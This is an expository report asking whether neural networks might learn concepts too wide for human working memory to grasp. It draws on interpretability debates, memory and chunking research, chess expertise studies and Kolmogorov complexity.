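# Whether learned models use concepts too large for people to hold in mind

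## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished program follows, and interpretability researchers try to recover it. Sometimes they find familiar things inside a network, such as units that respond to wheels or grass. At other times they find activity that clearly affects the output but that they can't put into words. People may never have had a use for the pattern, in which case someone could study it and name it. Or the pattern may have so many interacting parts that no one could hold them all in mind at once. Writers on artificial intelligence have raised this second possibility for more than a decade, mostly in passing.

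In the board game Go, for example, other groups have released open-source programs that play even better than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016. Anyone can download one and read every weight in it. Players have learned a good deal from the programs' estimates of each side's chance of winning from a given position. They have changed their minds about corner openings, and they find it easier to review their own games. They have learned much less from the programs' internals. In a review written a year or so after Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the researcher Daniel Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had drawn from the networks' internals, although some researchers had tried to visualise them. Filan could not tell whether this was for lack of trying.

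*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares researchers studying a neural network to a physicist who can see and move every atom at will. The researchers know the network's weights exactly. They can compute its output for any input, alter any part of it and repeat the experiment perfectly. But they usually lack a higher-level description of the intermediate quantities the network computes and how it uses them to produce its output.

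### Basic terms

In this report, a *concept* is a distinction that a person or a model draws among inputs and uses in further computation. This definition follows the two roles that Freiesleben (2023) gives concepts in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. A concept applies to some things and not to others, as the concept of a metro applies to the underground systems of both Munich and London. It also lets whoever has it do something. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, but every child now learns it. The hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that no living person understands.

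A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when an instance of the concept appears, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction. He finds that single units that researchers have credited with a concept often meet both conditions poorly, so he doubts that networks store their concepts in single units. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

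In psychology, *working memory* is the store that keeps a handful of items available for use during thought. *Long-term memory* is the large store from which people recall words, faces and multiplication tables. A *chunk* is a group of items that someone has learned so well that it takes up one place in working memory. For example, the letters of "nephew" are six items to a child learning the alphabet and one to a reader. George Miller, who introduced the idea in 1956, suggested that memorising may consist in forming chunks until there are few enough to recall. Matuschak's *Learning increasingly complex ideas may amount to forming larger effective chunk sizes* applies this to hard ideas, which a learner may finally grasp once the chunks for their components are large enough. This report uses *vocabulary* broadly, to mean all the terms, chunks and operations that a person or model already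 has for describing things.

*Compression* means stating data in fewer bits than a plain listing would take. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an ideal pendulum. One could list its position at every moment, or store an equation and the starting conditions and calculate the positions from those. A pattern's *description length* is the number of bits needed to state it in a given vocabulary, and it can differ greatly between vocabularies. Purely random data can't be compressed because they have no regularities to exploit. This reliance on regularities ties compression to understanding, but only loosely. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it but doesn't help anyone understand the document.

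### Where the question comes from

An early version of the question appeared in the comments on *AI risk*, a forum text. Armstrong (2014) published an edited version of the text that August in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*. The commenters used forum names. Shmi argued that an advanced machine might have goals as far beyond people as human ethics is beyond chimpanzees. EHeller doubted this because human languages seem able to express anything that anyone can explain. Armok_GoB objected that people cannot understand most of what their languages can express, such as extremely long texts or numbers with a great many digits that all matter. EHeller replied that people can write things down. A person can understand *Moby-Dick* without being able to recite it, so understanding something is different from holding all of it in mind at once.

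The_Duck replied that the two might be connected, and imagined a useful concept that takes 100,000 pages of English to write down. No page would make sense unless the reader had most of the others in working memory, and no shorter, higher-level version would exist. Such a concept would be "too big to fit in a human's working memory", and writing it down would not obviously help. The_Duck called this plausible but gave no actual example.

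Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, drew on his experience with image networks. He used to sketch a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple model such as a linear regression. It falls as models grow, and in Hubinger's account Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. It rises again towards human-level performance, because the concepts become crisp and recognisable. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Past human level, he expected the curve to fall again as models use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

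In a comment on a later post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah wrote that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition and that people should not take it too seriously. He based it on informal observations that a network for reading handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one, that larger image networks are perhaps slightly easier, and that AlexNet and InceptionV1 are noticeably easier still. He listed several rival explanations for this pattern, including overfitting, the packing of several features into the same neurons, and peculiarities of vision models. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, rejected the curve for language models because one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. All of this concerns the curve's dip and rise, and Olah cited no observation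 for its final fall, the only part that bears on concepts beyond human understanding.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a rival expectation. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth argues that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. The introductory site AISafety.info illustrates this with a car wheel. Describing the wheel atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful, such as those for its shape and how it turns, are enough to describe how it affects the rest of the car. Under the hypothesis, these small summaries are also the concepts people ordinarily use, and many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, even a very capable model would think largely in terms people can follow.

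The evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis is thinnest for generally superhuman systems, where it matters most. AISafety.info reports that comparisons among people, some animals and existing AI systems are consistent with the hypothesis, but that there are no data on generally superhuman systems and still no good technical definition of the hypothesis. Critics point out that even human cultures divide the world up differently. McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses Polynesian navigators, whose way of thinking about a voyage would be hard for modern sailors to follow. Some such differences prove little either way. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. The second will have no concept of blue, simply because it never received the data.

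Wentworth made a similar point about snow in the comments on McDougall's post, while revising a probability that the post had attributed to him. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, he said, but they would recognise it at once if they were somewhere snowy. He expected that most of an AI's unfamiliar concepts would likewise be ones people can use. But he added in brackets that an AI with really huge hardware might handle by brute force "abstractions which literally can't fit in a human brain". He did not say how large such an abstraction would be, or in what sense it would fail to fit.

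Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the optimistic side of this as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. It holds that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise, meaning those that use structure in the training data to handle new inputs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that looks for causal explanations inside the network, cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true, but they do not claim to have proved it. The conjecture covers only generalising algorithms, and a network may also have memorised some of its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

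### Storing and holding

These statements concern different limits. Wentworth's phrase about fitting in a brain suggests a limit on how much a person can store in total, while The_Duck meant how much a person can hold in mind at once. Olah was describing concepts that are hard for people to learn but still learnable, and he did not clearly have either limit in mind. Asked where AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, would fall on his curve, he guessed that it has abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He described the downward slope as a region where abstractions are extremely useful once internalised but take more and more work to internalise.

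A pattern can be very large even if a person needs to hold little of it in mind at once. Adding up a thousand prices takes many steps, but each step requires only the running total and the next price. In this report, the *width* of a pattern is the least information that the best step-by-step procedure must be able to hold at once, so the sum is long but narrow. Olah believed that something similar would prove true of whole networks. With enough labour, he thought, researchers could translate a network into code that people can read, though the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. No programmer has the whole kernel in mind, but programmers can understand it one piece at a time because the people who wrote it limited what a reader of each piece must know about the others. The_Duck's 100,000 pages are the opposite case, because the reader cannot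 understand any page separately.

A translation of this kind helps only if it is a *faithful explanation*, one that matches the network's steps as well as its outputs. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's, proposed a working test of whether the readable version could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the intermediate results to agree closely, layer by layer. Without that requirement, a narrow procedure could pass Goh's test by happening to give the same answers as a wide step, and we would learn nothing about how wide the network's own step was.

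Limited long-term storage seems less likely than limited working memory to put a single concept out of reach. Course notes from the University of Virginia describe long-term memory as slow to fill but practically infinite, since nobody fills it in a lifetime. This is a teacher's simplification, but it suggests that the practical difficulty is the time learning takes. Specialists can also divide up a body of knowledge too large for one person to learn, provided its parts can be understood separately. When they can't, people disagree about whether working patiently on paper could make up for a small working memory.

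### Four cases

With these terms, one can separate four things that a researcher might be facing inside a network.

| Case | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A concept people already have | The model draws a distinction that people draw too | "Wheel", in a network trained on photographs |
| A storable concept | People lack it but could learn it piece by piece and keep it in long-term memory | "Snow", for people who have never met any |
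| An irreducibly wide concept | Its parts must be considered together, in greater number than working memory holds, and no intermediate chunks break it up | The_Duck's interdependent pages, if the model has a compact form of them (hypothetical) |
| An incompressible regularity | A set of facts with no short description in anyone's vocabulary, the model's included | A very long number in which every digit matters |

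The condition in The_Duck's example that no shorter version exists is ambiguous. If there is no shorter version in any vocabulary, the pages are an incompressible regularity. A model that reproduces them has stored them, much as a telephone directory stores numbers, and has no insight that people lack. If the model does have a compact version, people might learn its terms and so acquire the concept, which would make it storable. The concept is irreducibly wide only if those terms cannot be built up in steps small enough to hold in mind. The claim that some machine concepts are too big for people therefore requires a pattern that is compact for the model and that people cannot learn through such steps.

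A researcher who fails to explain a network cannot tell from the failure alone which of the last three cases applies. A Go network may use a notion of good shape that no player has named but that a strong amateur could learn in a month. It may weigh forty stones jointly in a way that does not reduce to smaller judgements. Or it may have absorbed an enormous number of exceptions that follow no rule. Any of these would have produced the situation Filan found in the Go community.

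Filan's review adds that the first case can produce the same symptom. People have concepts that other people find easy, yet neuroscientists still cannot identify most of them from the wiring of the brain. In Go, mathematicians have satisfactorily worked out one part, the late endgame, using combinatorial game theory, so the human concept exists there and is written down. As far as Filan knew, nobody could say whether the networks had it.

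## How much people can hold in mind

Whether a concept is too large for people depends on how much a person can hold in mind at once. Psychologists have measured this since the 1950s. Their figures range from about four items to about eighty, depending on what they count as an item and how long the person has practised.

### From seven items to four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment that both found limits near seven. In one, a listener hears a single tone and says which of a known set it is. Listeners never confused the tones when the set had two or three, rarely when it had four, and often when it had five or more. Miller measured the limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. Judgements of pitch conveyed at most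 about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart. The figure was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness.

In the other kind of experiment, someone reads out a list and the listener repeats it. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in all. They can repeat about five words drawn from a set of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each, or 50 bits in all. Miller at first expected this limit to be a fixed number of bits too, but people recalled about twice as many bits with words as with digits.

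| Material | Bits per item | Items recalled | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits (0 or 1) | 1 | about 9 | about 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | about 7 | about 23 |
| Words from a set of 1,000 | about 10 | about 5 | about 50 |

The number of items falls by less than half between the top and bottom rows, while the total information rises more than fivefold. Miller concluded that memory span depends on the number of chunks and hardly at all on how much information each chunk contains. He thought it was a coincidence that both kinds of experiment gave numbers near seven.

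Miller also asked why people can recognise any of several hundred faces if they can't reliably tell seven tones apart. Faces differ in many properties at once, while the tones differed in only one. The only experiment he could find that came close used sounds that varied in six properties, including pitch, loudness and location. Listeners' ratings conveyed 7.2 bits, equivalent to naming about 150 different sounds without error. Each extra property raised the total but made judgements of each one less accurate. So a person can take in many properties of one object at once, but only roughly. He suspected a limit of around ten properties but said he had no objective evidence for it.

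*George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) reports that psychologists did rather little research on the numerical limit itself for about 40 years after Miller's paper. Cowan (2001) revised the limit in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, arguing that ordinary memory-span tests overstate the store's capacity because people regroup the items and repeat them silently. Someone who recalls eight items may be rehearsing five of them and holding only the other three in attention.

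Cowan therefore looked for experiments in which people could neither group items nor rehearse them. Some experiments flash so many items so briefly that people have no time to group them. Others block rehearsal by making people repeat a meaningless word aloud while the items are presented. He also looked for sudden drops in speed or accuracy as the number of items rises, and for indirect signs of a limit, such as people recalling long lists in bursts of about four. These methods gave averages of three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six. In Cowan's theory, the limit is on how much the focus of attention can hold, and everything a person deliberately recalls has to pass through that focus.

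Cowan acknowledged that this evidence is weak in one respect, because few researchers had measured chunks directly. For most of the experiments, he assumed that people had not combined items, because the task should have prevented it, and he supported this assumption with the agreement among many different procedures. He also listed seven opposing views, including that the real limit is on time, that different materials have separate limits, and that capacity is specific to each task.

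Cowan left out tasks in which people must store intermediate results while holding the original items. In one such task, people hear a continuous series of items and compare each with the one three places before it. This is difficult even though three items are fewer than four, probably because people must keep updating what they hold. Thinking through an unfamiliar concept is more like this task than like repeating a list, so people may be able to work with fewer than four parts at once.

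### Slots, shared resources and links

Psychologists also disagree about the form of the limit. Some think working memory has a fixed number of slots, each holding one item, and that any further item is lost altogether. Others think it is a resource that people spread over everything they are trying to remember, so each item becomes less precise as more are added. The two views predict different errors. If people try to remember the colours of eight squares, the slot view predicts good answers for a few squares and guesses for the rest, while the resource view predicts answers that are a little off for all eight.

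If memory has only four fixed slots, a person could not hold a fifth part of a large concept in mind at all. With a shared resource, a person could consider ten parts together, though perhaps too vaguely to work out correctly how they interact.

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that working memory is limited by the temporary links it can hold between items and their places, rather than by the number of items or their precision. He gave people lists of words and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. Oberauer analysed the answers with two models, one that assumes all-or-nothing memory and one that assumes memories of varying strength, and found that longer lists impaired memory for the links but not for the words. This is relevant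 to concepts with interacting parts, because these consist largely of links.

Researchers still disagree about how many units people can hold in mind. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare Cowan's four units with Juan Pascual-Leone's rival model, which has seven. The estimates may differ because experimenters show their displays for different lengths of time, or because only some researchers count the attention people use for the mental operations a task requires. In the first three experiments, long and brief presentations gave the same average capacity, and the two sets of scores correlated highly, so presentation time did not explain the gap there.

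*Keeping it real*, a 2021 review of research on visual attention, points out that how much people can hold in mind depends on how it is tested. People can follow only about four moving objects at once, but they can search a display of almost any size for an item that differs from everything else in a single feature, such as colour. If the target differs only in its combination of features, they have to inspect the items one by one. The limits are low when people must keep several things separate or combine them.

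### How chunks grow

Miller's span of five words from a set of 1,000 already shows what learning does for memory. Each word contains about three speech sounds, so a listener who repeats five words has repeated about 15 sounds. Miller described an experiment by Sidney Smith that produced the same effect deliberately. Consider these 18 binary digits:

101000100111001110

Nobody in the experiment could repeat a list of 18 binary digits, such as 101000100111001110, after hearing it once. But there are only eight possible groups of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. If we number these groups 0 to 7, the list becomes 504716, which is easy to repeat and to turn back into the original.

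Smith taught such schemes to 20 people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. All of them improved, but by less than the arithmetic predicted, because a person who is still working out the name of one group misses part of the next. The scheme gave its full benefit only after Smith had drilled himself at length and the translation was nearly automatic. He could repeat 12 digits from 0 to 7, so with groups of three he could repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups he reached about 40.

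Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied chunks that people had built up over years of playing chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters could reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds, while weaker players could not. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. They used positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and random arrangements of the same pieces.

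The master placed about 16 pieces correctly after his first look at the real middle-game positions, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. In a second set of real positions, chosen so that no exchange of pieces was in progress, the master got 81 per cent right, the club player 49 and the beginner 33. All three did worse on the random boards than the beginner had done on the real ones. If the master simply had a better memory, he should have kept some of his lead there. Remembering particular games doesn't explain his lead either, because he scored 83 per cent on the four positions he recognised in the second set and 79 per cent on the other five.

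The explanation is that the master sees familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembers each as one chunk. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks and the master recalls 20 pieces, each chunk must contain about four. Chase and Simon timed how players placed the pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players placed pieces from the same chunk less than two seconds apart and paused longer before starting the next chunk. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve its contents one by one from long-term memory.

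Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later reported that stronger players recall random positions better after all. Chunks can still explain this, because some familiar groups will turn up by chance on any shuffled board, and a master knows more of them. Further experiments confirmed the two-second boundary but found masters with substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. One master learned to reproduce as many as nine boards shown in succession, placing up to 160 pieces correctly. Researchers explained such feats by adding larger structures in long-term memory, called templates, to the original theory.

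In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson recalls recruiting Steve Faloon, a thoroughly typical undergraduate known in the scientific literature as S.F., for another test. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that Faloon could repeat seven digits at first and 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a long-distance runner, and he coded many groups of digits as running times. A runner might hear 3526 as 35 minutes and 26 seconds. Later experiments showed that such a code is not enough by itself, because even expert runners could reliably retrieve only the first two digits of a four-digit number from it. People with very large digit spans also notice other patterns and relations among the digits.

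Chase and Ericsson took results like this to mean that skill enlarges working memory itself. In their theory, an expert tags knowledge in long-term memory as relevant to the current task and can then retrieve it fast enough to use during thought. Their evidence came from a digit-span expert, a mental calculator and a waiter with an exceptional memory for orders. They also recount the older example of skilled telegraph operators, who could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message. Cowan would describe the same people as having an ordinary capacity of about four chunks with very good access to long-term memory. Under either description, practice can greatly increase how much material of a familiar kind someone can keep available.

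None of these feats shows that anyone can consider 79 independent things together. S.F. had to recall the digits in order, which he could do one group at a time. If Chase and Simon are right about labels, a chess master with five chunks in mind is holding five labels, and has to unpack a chunk to use its contents. This works well when a chunk affects the rest of the position as a unit. If every piece in one group interacted differently with every piece in another, the labels would help little.

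In Cowan's account, a person must attend to several items at once to link them into a new chunk, so a chunk formed in one step can have only about four parts. That chunk can then become part of a larger one, so three rounds of combining four at a time would cover 64 elements. Cowan concluded that people can in theory enlarge their chunks "endlessly, little by little".

*The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a draft on an online forum, applies this limit to research. It argues that nobody could invent an idea with 30 parts that must all be considered at once until someone found a way to see it as having fewer parts. The draft accepts that writing on a whiteboard stretches the limit somewhat, perhaps to ten chunks, but admits that this number is made up. An idea can be reduced to fewer parts only if each group of four means something on its own. Otherwise, there is nothing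 to learn at the first step. Chess positions and Morse code easily meet this condition, but an irreducibly wide concept by definition does not.

### Whether chunking is compression

Smith's method is clearly a form of compression, at least in the number of items to be remembered. It is less certain whether people's ordinary chunks are also compressed. Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009), in *Compression in visual working memory*, showed people displays of colours in which some pairs occurred together more often than others. With experience, people came to remember more colours from these displays. Mathy and Feldman (2012), in *What's magic about magic numbers?*, used lists of digits that contained regular runs, such as 3, 4, 5, 6. People recalled more when the runs allowed the list to be shortened more. On their account, Miller's seven and Cowan's four may describe the same capacity, because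 seven ordinary digits usually contain enough regularity to be shortened to about four chunks.

Norris and Kalm (2021), in *Chunking and data compression in verbal short-term memory*, doubted that familiar phrases generally take up less room in memory. A listener who hears a familiar phrase may store all its words separately, lose parts of them, and use knowledge of the phrase to fill the gaps at recall. This knowledge then helps repair the memory without making it smaller. If a familiar phrase does take up less room, people should also remember the other words in the list better, whereas if it only aids repair, the benefit should fall mainly on the phrase itself.

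Compression is the more hopeful account of chunking for wide concepts, because a chunk that frees space in memory leaves room to consider something else with it. Chunking that only helps people repair memories would make recall more reliable without helping them relate the chunk to other things. The chess and digit-span results fit either account up to a point, since both tasks measure recall.

### Considering several variables together

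The items in a memory test can be unrelated, but the parts of a wide concept interact. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, therefore proposed measuring capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process in a single decision. They meant this to cover reasoning in which people represent the relations explicitly, and did not expect the same limit in learned associations or in specialised mental processes that handle a narrow range of inputs.

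Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, then tested the limit with statistical interactions. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, a third variable, such as icing, would change how much flavour affects the preference for fresh cakes. The number of variables that act jointly is the *interaction order*. An interaction of order four is a joint effect of four variables that no sum of effects of smaller groups of them can reproduce.

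The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading data of this kind. Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data with an incomplete written description, and participants chose the wording that made the description fit the graph. The researchers tried to keep the amount of reading the same for easier and harder problems. For example, they compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, so that both the single problem and the pair had eight bars and about the same amount of text. They also phrased the descriptions so that people could treat the lowest-level difference as a single thing, a preference.

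People's accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. They made remarks such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most that people can process together.

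The participants were capable people with relevant training, and the graphs showed them all the data, so they did not fail because they forgot the numbers. This experiment comes closer than any other described here to showing people a pattern too wide for them. But a five-way interaction is not wide in this report's sense. Five two-valued variables give 32 bars, and a person can calculate the size of the interaction by going through the bars one at a time, adding some and subtracting the others according to a fixed rule, while keeping track of only a running total and the current bar. The participants instead had to see how the 32 bars related to one another and match this to a sentence, which they could not do.

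The experiment does not support Halford's stronger claim, in the University of Queensland's announcement, that people would be unable to understand a world with five dimensions. Mathematicians prove theorems about five-dimensional space by algebra, whether or not they can picture it. His practical warning follows more directly from the results. According to the university, he expected some overloaded workers to stop and others to make wrong decisions because they had simplified the problem by leaving out some of the variables. An interpretability researcher could also leave out variables and believe that the simplified version was the network's whole method.

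### The length of a rule

Some concepts are hard to learn even though they involve few variables. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied this with eight objects that differed in three two-valued features, such as size, colour and shape. Each category contained four of the objects, and people had to learn which four from examples. There are six types of category, counting two categories as the same type if swapping features or values turns one into the other. In the easiest type, one feature determines membership, as when the category is all the black objects. In the next, membership depends on two features together, as when the category is black triangles and white squares. Three types of intermediate difficulty follow. In the hardest type, changing any one feature moves an object into or out of the category.

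Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, found that such categories are harder to learn when the shortest rule that picks out their members is longer. The rules use only "and", "or" and "not", and their length is the number of features in them, counting repeats. "Black" has a length of one, "black and triangular, or white and square" has a length of four, and the shortest rule for the hardest type has a length of ten.

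The hardest type has three variables, fewer than Halford's participants could handle. So a concept can be hard because its rule is long, even when it has few enough variables to hold in mind. But someone who already thinks in odd and even numbers can restate the hardest rule as "has an odd number of the properties large, black and triangular", which describes the same four objects and is much shorter than the version with ten mentions.

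A newly defined term saves effort only once a person has learned it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues (2019) gave people written rules like those a machine-learning system might produce and asked what followed from them. People took longer when the rules were longer, and newly defined terms slowed them down especially, even though they had the definitions in front of them. Accuracy changed much less than speed. The explanations were fairly small, and people could work through them with enough time.

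Smith's students had the same difficulty with their newly learned codes, and Matuschak, in *Complex ideas may be hard to learn*, describes it in textbook readers. A reader who has just met a dozen new terms will get little from a sentence that uses several of them together. He compares studying quantum computing to reading a book that starts in English and gradually turns into Spanish. An explanation of a network's concepts could fail for this reason on a first reading and succeed after a month's study. So an experimenter testing whether a concept is too wide would have to give people a month to study it.

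### What people keep in long-term memory

Long-term memory can hold far more than four items. A chess master is usually estimated to have stored some 50,000 chunks. Masters remember positions less well when the positions are replaced with their mirror images, which suggests that each chunk is a specific pattern on specific squares, and that general principles alone would not account for the masters' memory. People who have seen thousands of photographs once each can later pick out most of them from pairs of old and new pictures. The study of S.F. concluded that, with a suitable system and practice, there was "seemingly no limit to memory performance". It tested one person on digits, so it can't establish that for all material, but nobody in these experiments reached a limit on what they could store.

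People can learn a very large number of distinctions, including many they cannot describe. The standard example is the sexing of day-old chicks. Hatcheries want to separate the females early, and professional sexers do this very quickly by looking at a small area under the tail. They learned through long practice and typically could not say exactly what they were looking for. A concept that experts can use but not explain might seem likely to have too many interacting parts to put into words.

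Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that the distinction chick sexers rely on is narrow enough to explain in brief written instructions. It had stayed unspoken because nobody had worked out how to describe it. With an experienced sexer's help, they identified where to look and what contrast in shape to look for. After reading the instructions, people who had never sexed a chick classified photographs about as well as professionals did. The instructions did not replace the whole skill, since photographs are easier than live chicks on a production line, where a sexer must also hold the bird and find the right spot quickly.

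## How the size of a pattern depends on the terms used

The right terms made the chick sexers' skill easy to state. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the length of descriptions, explains how this can happen and why the same pattern can be larger for one mind than for another.

A panel has 20 switches and a lamp. The lamp lights when an odd number of five particular switches are on, and the other 15 switches do nothing. A rule that depends on whether a count is odd or even is a *parity rule*. There are 15,504 ways to choose five switches out of 20, and each gives a different rule of this kind. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16,384 possibilities, so identifying the panel's rule takes about 14 bits.

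### The shortest description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list.

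The length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it, so mathematicians first choose a *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program. The complexity of a string x on the universal machine U is then

K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this definition with one technical condition, that no valid program may be the beginning of another valid program.

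Choosing a different machine V changes the number, but only within limits. The *invariance theorem* states that for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two machines and does not depend on x. The proof is short. Take the shortest program that prints x on V, and put in front of it an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. The result prints x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

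Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found this theorem independently between 1964 and 1966, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Kolmogorov concluded that, for practical purposes, even the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* has a single value.

### The cost of translation

Even if Kolmogorov was right about novels, a pattern that is short for a machine need not be about as short for a person. The theorem guarantees that c is the same for every string, but it puts no upper limit on c.

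*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that any string has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. For example, someone could build a machine that prints *War and Peace* when its program is the single digit 1, and that runs any program starting with 0 as an ordinary program. This machine is universal, and the novel's complexity on it is one bit. An interpreter that makes an ordinary computer behave like this machine has to contain the novel, so in this case c is as large as the novel. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) adds that changing the machine can reverse which of two strings is more complex.

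The usual remedy is to allow only "natural" machines, meaning those with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. This works well for programming languages, which people designed for similar purposes. But nobody knows whether a short interpreter exists between people and neural networks, so the remedy can't settle anything about them.

The constant c matters most for short strings. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) compares c to the length of a compiler, which is negligible next to an enormous file but can be far longer than a short one. *LT^2C^2* (2013) applies complexity to short sequences and calls the choice of machine a fundamental problem for them. A single concept is a short string in this sense, because a person may have to learn much of the vocabulary that makes it short before stating it.

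A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes two gigabytes to write down. Anyone with the full list of weights has all the network's terms, so conveying the terms takes at most two gigabytes. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) cites an estimate that people know somewhat more than a megabyte about their own language. If nothing much shorter than the list of weights would convey the terms, a person would have to learn roughly a thousand times as much as it takes to speak a language. The invariance theorem would still hold, but its constant would be too large for anyone to learn that much information.

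### Paying for a new term

The *conditional complexity* K(x | H) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also has H as an input. If H stands for everything a person already knows, K(x | H) measures how much more that person would need to be told to know the pattern. For someone who knows about odd and even numbers, the panel's rule takes about 14 bits to describe, plus a few words to say that it is a parity rule.

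Now imagine someone who can add and subtract, and can check whether several switches are all on, but has never thought of odd and even. This person could still write the rule as a sum. For two switches a and b, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off, the sum is a + b − 2ab. It equals 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. For five switches the sum has 31 terms, one for every group that can be formed from them:

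| Switches in the group | Number of such groups | Amount to add if all of them are on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | −8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 |

For example, if three of the five switches are on, the sum is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and the lamp lights. Writing out the sum requires naming each of the 31 groups. Naming a single switch out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, naming a pair takes 7.6, and larger groups take more, up to 13.9 for the group of five. Naming all 31 groups takes about 274 bits, not counting the bits needed to state the amounts in the last column.

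Learning the word "odd" saves about 260 bits on each rule. If explaining the word takes 1,000 bits, writing out the sums is shorter overall for up to three panels, and using the word is shorter for four or more. Scientific terms are useful for the same reason. A student spends weeks learning what "energy" means and then uses it in thousands of problems.

The 274 bits are the length of a plain listing, not K(x | H). A program can define new terms, so the shortest one would define "odd" and then name five switches, or at least use the regular doubling in the table. K(x | H) is the length of the shortest possible explanation, and no program can calculate it in general. A researcher who has found only the 31-term sum cannot conclude that nothing shorter exists.

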